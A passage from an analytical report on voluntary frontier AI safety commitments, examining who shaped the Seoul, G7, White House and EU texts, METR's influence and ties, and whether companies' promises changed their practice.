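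The closest Chinese equivalent of a Seoul safety framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory on neither list. Elmgren and colleagues report that it published a detailed process for managing frontier risks in the same month, together with the consultancy Concordia AI. They also report that none of the Chinese companies that had signed at Seoul had yet fulfilled its commitments. Chinese developers may do more in private. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks internally (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*).

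Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul text. A larger group, including those three, signed a Chinese text that leaves out Seoul's most demanding promise, so the companies that signed only the Chinese text can hardly be called rule-takers in relation to Seoul.

### The countries that supported the G7 code

Governments outside the G7 had much less room to adapt its code. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024, six months after G7 leaders published the finished text. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, said the members would work to implement the existing principles and code, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*.

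By October 2025 the Friends Group had 57 countries and the EU as members, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Seven were the G7 countries. Another 24 were EU states, which were represented at least indirectly because the EU takes part in the G7. The remaining 26, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria, were not represented when the G7 agreed the code. Brazil, China and South Africa were not in the group. The group had grown to 66 countries and regions by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for stronger AI rules.

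Members gave modest reasons for joining. *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the framework was consistent with existing Australian policy and with global principles the country already supported. Australia also expected the group to bring more Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion. A country that already agrees with a text gives up little by supporting it, and Australia could hope for some influence over what came next.

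The Emirati minister for AI, Omar Sultan AlOlama, spoke mainly about prestige. Arab News quoted a post in which he called his country "a symbol of innovation and collaboration", and noted that the UAE was then the only Arab member. Japan had its own interest in a large membership, because a code with dozens of supporters looks more global than one with seven. Nordot (2024) reported that Kishida wanted to lead the making of global rules for generative AI together with like-minded countries.

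Joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group commits a government to little. The Japanese ministry describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries that support the "spirit" of the process. At its second in-person meeting, in March 2026, the group adopted an action plan of voluntary projects, such as workshops, and promised to share it in later international discussions (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Members can use these projects to influence how organisations use the code, but CAIDP's timeline of the process up to that meeting lists no revision of the code.

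Companies and other organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which Japan launched in February 2025. Anthropic joined only that October, although two years earlier the G7's code had reused much of a pledge that Anthropic helped to make.

The term "rule-taker" fits the 26 countries better than it fits most of the companies, because the countries supported a text that others had already finished. But it doesn't necessarily describe their role in other texts. South Korea, one of the 26, announced the Seoul commitments jointly with Britain, for example.

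## What part did safety nonprofits and outside experts play?

Nonprofits and outside experts helped companies and governments produce the three texts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, helped invent the safety framework, and thirteen outside experts wrote the EU code. Several of the outsiders had worked for a developer or a government, or later joined one, so it is often hard to tell company text from outside text.

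### METR's founding proposal

METR claims in its survey of company policies that it introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, the year the first company adopted one. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit it planned to leave.

METR's claim to the idea is credible, but it is still unclear who wrote the individual clauses of Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic issued that policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). But METR wrote there that it had already been "consulting with several parties" about such policies, and Anthropic credited METR with the general approach at the time. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, similarly recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch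 the basic idea".

METR thought a good policy needed five components:

1. Limits: the signs of dangerous capability that would make further scaling unsafe.
2. Protections: the safeguards a company needs to contain catastrophic risks.
3. Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs.
4. Response: readiness to pause if a model passes the limits and the company cannot improve its safeguards quickly.
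5. Accountability: ways for others to verify that the company is keeping its promises, for third parties to criticise the policy, and for everyone to see changes to it.

The first four have clear counterparts in the Seoul commitments, and the fifth has a partial one. METR wanted key stakeholders to be able to tell whether a company was following its policy, but at Seoul companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved.

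To illustrate the proposal, METR described one model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon and another that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. Anthropic's first policy covered both dangers.

METR hoped the proposal would appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. People who wanted a moratorium would get one if tests found dangerous capabilities, and people who thought it was too early to worry would see development continue if the tests found none. The proposal depended on accurate tests, and METR acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building them.

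The proposal also allowed a company to continue past its limits if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It described the policies as a first step for developers rather than a design for policymakers, and it edited this passage in October 2023 because readers feared it would seem to offer a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky hoped company practices would become the "floor" for regulation if political support was strong. If support was weak, he thought they might be the best option available. Governments adopted the idea at Seoul within eight months, but kept it voluntary.

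### METR's money and ties

METR accepts no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, and its supporters include several foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. METR planned to use the money to develop tests of autonomous AI agents and help companies and governments run them, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

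METR advises the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, under a contract that provides a small part of its income. This is one of the four risks that the EU code requires signatories to treat as systemic. METR also helped design the companies' approach and compared the resulting policies, and the AI Office, as regulator, will judge some of the same companies.

METR also depends on the companies for access, which can give them influence over it even without payment. They give METR large amounts of free model use, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies that build them. The four companies let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence, but they could approve which of that evidence it released, according to METR's own posts, reproduced in Backlist's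 *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as one example. Another was that METR was then willing to accept donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

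Karnofsky is the closest personal link between METR and Anthropic. He helped with the framing and language of the 2023 proposal, although METR credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design. METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, written before he moved to Anthropic, describes him as an unpaid adviser to METR and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. Through his spouse, he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it and joined full-time in January 2025.

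Because of these ties, METR's support for the idea and Anthropic's adoption of it are not independent judgements that it was sound. The ties do not show, however, that Anthropic dictated METR's proposal.

METR also supported the idea publicly at Seoul. In the UK government press release, Barnes called international agreement on "red lines" vital and said she was excited to see many parties agreeing to set them. Each company had agreed only to set its own lines, which fell short of international agreement on where the lines should be.

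Three months later METR published the first version of its survey of company policies. The December 2025 version compares twelve policies and includes extracts from the EU code and a Californian law alongside them. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. It found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments by then. This does not necessarily breach the commitments, because they allow other kinds of threshold. METR describes the policies without ranking them, so readers have to judge how much the gaps matter.

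### Other groups outside the companies

The director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the Seoul commitments, and its former deputy director, Markus Anderljung, became one of the EU code's vice-chairs. Anderljung had earlier worked on secondment at the British Cabinet Office.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body funded by its member companies. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, called the Seoul commitments a significant step forward and offered to help put them into practice. Because of the Forum's funding, his support is weak evidence of what people outside the industry thought.

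SaferAI, a French nonprofit, had one of the three non-company seats on the OECD's reporting task force. The Future Society was more openly critical in the EU debate, through Amin Oueslati, who works on European AI policy there. Nemitz and Oueslati compared providers' complaints about the code with Google's early claim that it could not handle requests to remove personal information from its search results. Google now processes them routinely. They also predicted that American courts might treat a company's refusal to follow the code as evidence of negligence, which would make refusing more expensive, but they cited no case where a court had done so.

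The British government's Seoul press release quoted nine people from outside the two host governments and the signatory companies, including Meserole, Barnes and several academics. None claimed to have written any of the Seoul text. Some asked for more than the companies had promised. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that companies' thresholds needed to be "interoperable", whereas under the Seoul text each company can define its own.

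Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who endorsed the Seoul commitments as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has since joined one of the companies that signed them. He helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, as Anthropic notes, and in August 2026, having recently stepped down from Carnegie, he became Anthropic's first global affairs chief, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief*. The move came more than two years after Seoul, so it is poor evidence about his motives in 2024, but it shows how a developer can gain expertise and contacts by hiring from the institutions that advise governments.

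### How the Commission chose the EU code's chairs

Outside experts had much more formal power over the EU code, because they wrote the drafts. In its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the European AI Office invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs or vice-chairs by 25 August 2024. It would select them for their expertise, ability to do the job and independence.

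Candidates could not have any financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the code. But the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed. The work was unpaid and required time every week from September to April, with some intensive periods. This favoured people whose universities or other employers could spare them.

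The Commission announced its choices on 30 September. A week earlier, three members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right, liberal and Green groups, had asked how it was selecting the chairs and how they could produce an adequate code in so little time. Kroet reported that the members had received no answer when the first plenary meeting opened.

IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced the Commission's biographies of the thirteen, which describe their careers but not the interests they had declared. The table shows their positions at the time and some of their other roles.

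| Group | Name | Position in 2024 | Other relevant roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | Director, ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation | Board member of Spain's AI supervisory agency |
| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | Law professor, Frankfurt | Founding member of the European Copyright Society |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Researcher, Stanford | Works on the effects of general-purpose AI on society |
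| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | Law professor, Ottawa | Studies technology, human rights and equality |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | Works on AI in science and medicine |
| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Researcher, Oxford | Founded AI for People, a nonprofit; has studied algorithmic bias |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent systems designer | Helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's research team; formerly at DeepMind |
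| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Professor, Montréal | Founded Mila, an AI research institute |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Director, KIRA Center, a Berlin nonprofit | Lead writer of an international report on AI safety |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Doctoral student, Cambridge | Co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute; formerly at Mila |
| Company governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Fellow, Stanford | Member of the European Parliament, 2009–2019 |
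| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | Formerly at GovAI and the British Cabinet Office |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Doctoral student, Stanford | Fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center |

According to these biographies, none of the thirteen held a post at a model provider. Only Zacherl's biography lists a frontier developer as a past employer.

They had closer links with governments and with each other. Zacherl, Rajkumar and Anderljung had all worked for the British government, and Rajkumar had also co-created its AI Safety Summit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. All three leaders of the group on technical safeguards were connected through Bengio, who was lead author of the report for which Privitera was lead writer and had founded the institute where Rajkumar had done research.

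This may help explain why company frameworks, the Seoul text and the EU code resemble each other. The EU code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. METR's survey presents this clause alongside the companies' own thresholds. The EU drafters could have learned the approach from companies, from METR or while working for the British government. The AI Office also wanted the code to take account of international approaches, and gave the G7 code as an example. Several of these influences may have contributed to the resemblance.

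In their notes in the second draft, the chairs treated providers' objections as consultation comments, not as pressure. There should be a fuller record of the private workshops, because the AI Office promised in its call to make those discussions transparent, for example by giving all participants the minutes. Campaign groups later said this had not happened.

### Did these groups narrow the debate?

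One criticism of the safety nonprofits is that they share funders, staff and concerns with the developers, and so drew official attention towards catastrophic risks and away from harms that AI already causes. The evidence that they share concerns is strong. METR's 2023 proposal concentrated on biological weapons and self-copying models, and most companies adopted similar concerns. In METR's survey, only the policies of Cohere and Nvidia list illegal discrimination as a risk.

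The EU's rules on participation may have added to the imbalance. Academics and independent experts could join the drafting as individuals from anywhere, but civil society organisations needed a presence in the EU and had to show that they represented a wider group affected by the code. An American specialist in model testing could therefore take part more easily than an American civil rights group.

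The criticism applies less well to the change to the EU code's clause on discrimination. CDT, the civil liberties group, opposed the change, and the chairs, several of whom came from AI safety, made it only after Google and Microsoft had asked for it. Concern about catastrophic risks may have made discrimination easier to drop, but the known requests to drop it came from developers.

People concerned about catastrophe also disagreed among themselves about the companies' approach. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists one post that calls these policies "pauses done right" and another that calls them "Risk Management Done Wrong".

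The more favourable view is that these groups asked companies for more than they wanted to give, and supplied governments with expertise they lacked. The second claim is easier to support, because Rajkumar and Zacherl helped to build the British institute that tests advanced models, and the AI Office pays METR for technical help.

The groups may also have changed what companies do. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like its scaling policy. He now works for the company and helped design the policy, so he is not neutral, but he also admits he doubts whether the result justified the effort.

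*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how Anthropic's promise to pause weakened. The policy's first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2026 the company stopped promising to pause and turned some of its more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on risk.

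Williams and Freund, both writing for GovAI, were at first rather critical of the change. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They wanted firmer commitments in return, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before the release of highly capable models. They also objected that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress.

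GovAI's staff became more positive on closer study. They accepted Anthropic's argument that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and they thought it better for a company to drop a promise openly than to keep one it would not follow. They gave reasons for changing their minds, and they still held that Anthropic's own argument obliged it to press harder for regulation. A critic could nonetheless take the change as proof that they think too much like the company.

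Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and he led Anthropic's rewrite. He maintains that a voluntary pause was never a core aim and that careful companies should not have to slow down alone. METR's original proposal partly supports him, since it allowed an exception for that situation. But it also made readiness to pause one of the five components, and a company using the exception was expected to admit that its scaling was no longer safe.

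He now thinks that language was too strong, because the evidence may stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its Level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a company to stop at a fixed line. It also leaves the company to decide what to do while the evidence is unclear, and neither METR nor GovAI could prevent Anthropic from changing its policy.

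METR has continued to examine Anthropic's work, and lists external reviews of two sections of the company's August 2026 risk report, on automated research and on misaligned behaviour by models. Under the new policy, Anthropic must obtain an independent review only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed significant material from the report.

Outside experts had more success with external evaluation in the EU code, where they controlled the draft and a law backed it. Providers wanted to avoid compulsory testing by outsiders, but the chairs kept the requirement, with exemptions. Evaluators such as METR also stood to gain from the clause, because it gave companies a reason to let them test models.

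## Did the commitments ask for anything companies were not already doing?

If a promise only describes what a company already does, the company can keep it in full without changing anything. Additionality, or what a promise adds to a company's existing plans, therefore has to be tested separately from compliance.

### A method for measuring additionality

The test has four steps:

1. Record what the company did before the date of the promise.
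2. Read what the clause requires, including phrases such as "as appropriate" that allow a company to do less.
3. Look at what the company did afterwards.
4. Ask what else could explain any change, such as a new law, demand from customers or a rival's example.

The last step is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the promise. If a company ignored an idea for some time and then acted just before a deadline in the promise, the promise is a likely cause. Comparing signers with similar companies that never signed can also help, although the companies that signed may be the ones that already meant to act.

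A clause that describes what leading companies already do can still be new for others. The promise to publish a safety framework, for example, required nothing new of Anthropic but a good deal of G42 and Naver. Even a clause that is new for a company has no effect if the company ignores it.

| Clause | Practice before | Practice afterwards | Probable addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming before release (White House, July 2023) | Not measured | 10 of 16 signatories had disclosed some by the end of 2024 | Unclear for leaders; little sign of effect on several followers |
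| Security of unreleased weights (White House, July 2023; Seoul, May 2024) | Not measured | 5 or 6 of 16 White House signatories had disclosed measures by the end of 2024; 11 of 12 safety frameworks covered it in December 2025 | More disclosure; effect on security unknown |
| Publishing a safety framework (Seoul, May 2024) | 3 of the 16 original signatories had one | 10 of the same 16 had one by about February 2025 | Nothing for three leaders; a new document for seven others |
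| Stopping at a threshold (Seoul, May 2024) | Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised it | In December 2025, 9 of 12 frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and 8 for halting development | A new promise for several followers, with wide discretion |
| External evaluation (Bletchley, November 2023; EU code, July 2025) | Britain already had some access to companies' models | Uneven access in 2024 and 2025; EU fines possible from August 2026 | Little at Bletchley; a firmer duty in the EU code |

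### The White House pledge

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that had made the White House pledge by July 2024. They divided its eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team considered evidence up to the end of 2024.

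The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking audio and visual content | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
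| Public reports on models | 64% | Every company reported its models' capabilities |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | The wording was too vague to score consistently |
| Information sharing | 53% | Every company had joined a forum; only Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Six companies disclosed none; only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk in the pledge |
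| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of unreleased weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The two figures for model weight security differ because the study's detailed table gives Palantir full marks, while its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero.

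These scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reports, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well and still score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that complete openness about security could make the weights easier to steal, but they think other companies could say more without much risk, because at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security indicators.

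The study doesn't measure whether the pledge changed what companies did. Its automated searches looked for evidence dating back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the pledge, so a company could earn points for work it had already done. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent could therefore mean that the pledge changed a great deal at OpenAI, or that OpenAI was already doing most of what it pledged. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they did.

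All sixteen companies reported what their models could do. The researchers attribute this to market forces, since companies that sell models benefit from describing their abilities. They also suspect that the first seven companies scored higher because the pledge fitted the way those companies already worked. This would make sense if the seven had supplied much of its content.

Information sharing is better evidence that the companies did something new. All sixteen joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. The US government had not yet announced the institute when the first fifteen companies made the pledge, so they were not already doing this. But the government created the opportunity, and the companies might have taken it without a pledge.

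The timing is harder to interpret for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the pledge (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Four large companies are unlikely to have set up a joint organisation in five days, so they had probably planned it already, perhaps while negotiating the pledge.

The red-teaming pledge left companies free to decide what to do with the results. Ee and O'Brien point out that it did not explain how the tests would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would see the final version. A company that already red-teamed its models had little to change. The six companies that disclosed no red-teaming were Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce. The pledge may have been new for some of them, but there is no public sign that they acted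 on it. It may also not have covered their models, since it applied only to very powerful ones.

A later promise may have achieved more on weight security than the first one did. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found that Cohere, Meta and Nvidia had disclosed no measures to protect their model weights. All three later published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and METR finds a section on weight security in each. METR's standard was looser, since it recorded only whether a framework covered the subject. The Seoul commitments therefore probably got these companies to disclose more about their security, but it is unclear whether the weights are any safer.

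### How many companies published a safety framework?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to test, because frameworks are public and were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Before Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that METR dates to 8 February 2025, gives the count closest in time to the deadline. An early version lists eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and one from Magic, which had just joined. Nvidia, another late signatory, had published its framework by the time METR's *Common Elements* (2025) came out that March. That brought the total to twelve of the twenty signatories.

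The total was still twelve in December 2025. A later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance instead of writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card published that July, the campaign group Future of Life Institute still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

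Seven of the original signatories (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) had no framework before Seoul and published one by about the deadline. The British government's request of September 2023 had not led Amazon, Meta or Microsoft to produce a detailed framework.

Some companies may instead have written their frameworks because of the EU code. Its drafters published their first version in November 2024, and companies could see that it would require a framework. This might explain Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks, but it is a weaker explanation for those of G42 and Naver, which have not signed the code.

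Companies that did not sign at Seoul make a less helpful comparison. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had published no framework by June 2026, but the three Chinese companies that did sign had not published one by METR's later count either. The lack of frameworks may therefore have more to do with conditions in China than with whether a company signed. Outside China, the Seoul commitments probably caused several companies to write frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all.

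Not every company that published a framework had fully implemented it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records that Anthropic said it had implemented most of its framework, and that OpenAI was still implementing its own. The extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta was unclear.

### How much do the frameworks contain?

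*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

A company could get these scores without breaking its Seoul commitments, which are much less demanding than the criteria. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promised there.

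A company that copied the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where this company would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Neither practice requires a scientific breakthrough. The Seoul commitments spread the idea of a framework from the leaders to other companies, but did not oblige those companies to match the content of the leaders' frameworks.

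In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 report card, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B minus. xAI received a D for its published framework, and Alibaba and Z.ai, which had not published one, received a D minus. The institute attributed the two Chinese companies' grades largely to China's regulations. It also noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Later improvements may therefore be due more to law than to the companies' Seoul commitments.

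### Did companies promise to stop?

The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with excessive risk repeated what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in 2023. It was new for most other signatories, and they adopted it unevenly. By METR's count, six of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

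Meta, Microsoft and G42 made written promises that they had not made in a framework before, but such promises are often loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lead them all to lower their standards together. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked a breached threshold to a decision about release.

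Even when a company restricts a model's release, it is hard to establish why. In early 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the models that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Restricting such a model fits the Seoul commitments, but it was already Anthropic's policy before the summit, and a company might also do so for fear of lawsuits or government action.

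A clause that repeats what a leading company already does could still be useful if it kept the company from abandoning the practice later. The Seoul clause did not do this. The institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all since weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally.

### The dispute over access after Bletchley

Before Seoul, Britain tried to get companies to promise external evaluation. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, ministers announced that companies had agreed to testing before release, but six months later there was a dispute over whether they had made any such promise.

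The written outcome, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as participants. It says that developers have a responsibility to test their models and that governments should make sure external tests take place before and after release. It contains no promise by any company to hand over an unreleased model.

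Ministers described a firmer agreement. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers welcomed companies' "commitments" to work with the new AI Safety Institute to allow testing before deployment. Sunak's word "deepen" implies that the companies were already giving Britain some access.

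Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had since given the institute access to models before release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its most powerful model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Other company sources worried about leaked secrets and delayed releases.

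Readers of the newsletter then questioned whether the companies had broken a promise. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley testing session, which produced no specific commitments. Another thought a verbal agreement was likely because the companies had not denied one when journalists asked, but this reader accepted that the companies had broken no specific written commitment. The newsletter's writers revised their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

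A committee of British MPs sided with the government on what had been agreed. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models, which "if true" would undermine its work. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, and they regarded such a refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement.

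If only the written statement counts, the companies broke no promise, because it didn't commit them to giving access. If the ministers' account is right, three large developers had not kept their word by April 2024. Either way, the Bletchley summit had added little by then, since Britain already had some access before the summit and only one company was reported to have given access before release.

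Access later improved in places. By the end of 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with the American institute. But Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by not publishing key safety information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March. A summary of TIME's coverage, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, adds that the British institute did not get the model before release. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute. Both statements would be true if Google had shared it only after release.

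The lawmakers had a stronger case on publication than on access. Under the Seoul text, companies should be open about their assessments but need to consider government evaluations only "as appropriate".

In April 2024, Google DeepMind was the only one of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic reported to have given Britain early access. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that by September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies, while campaigners criticised Google DeepMind. Companies appear to have decided about access one model at a time, which is hard to reconcile with a promise made at Bletchley or Seoul guiding them.

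### Duties that went beyond existing frameworks

The EU code included several measures that even leading companies had not put in their frameworks, most clearly an assessment of harmful manipulation. In METR's December 2025 survey, only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's frameworks cover manipulation, and Nvidia has not signed the code.

The EU code of practice makes manipulation part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's formal risk assessment. Anthropic's framework at the time covered weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to May 2025, two months before the code. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, but METR does not list persuasion for the second. Both companies may have studied manipulation outside their frameworks.

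The code also requires risk tiers that are measurable and based on a model's capabilities. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The requirement is therefore demanding for the leading companies. It would be more demanding for Cohere, which has signed the code but has no capability thresholds in its framework, though it applies to Cohere only if one of its models is capable enough to count as a systemic risk.

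Another new duty is to send a regulator a safety report on each model that poses systemic risk. By the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed arrangements for sharing non-public information with the American government.

The code's requirement for independent evaluation is less new for companies that already used outside testers. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of them. For such a company, the code mainly makes an existing practice mandatory, with exemptions. The code's protection for outside researchers may bring more change, because research cited by Wang and colleagues found that companies' rules on outside research were unclear and uneven, and that researchers might fear legal action.

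It is too early to say how much these duties have changed what companies do, because fines have been possible only since August 2026. Much of the evidence also goes to the AI Office, where outsiders cannot easily see it.

A law can also add enforcement without requiring much that leading developers weren't already doing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which most of them had already done, but Stelling and colleagues note that a company can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds that, across American states up to June 2026, the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

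### The New Delhi commitments

The same test applies to the commitments India announced at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with the Indian organisations BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket AI.

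*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two commitments. Companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen their testing of AI in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

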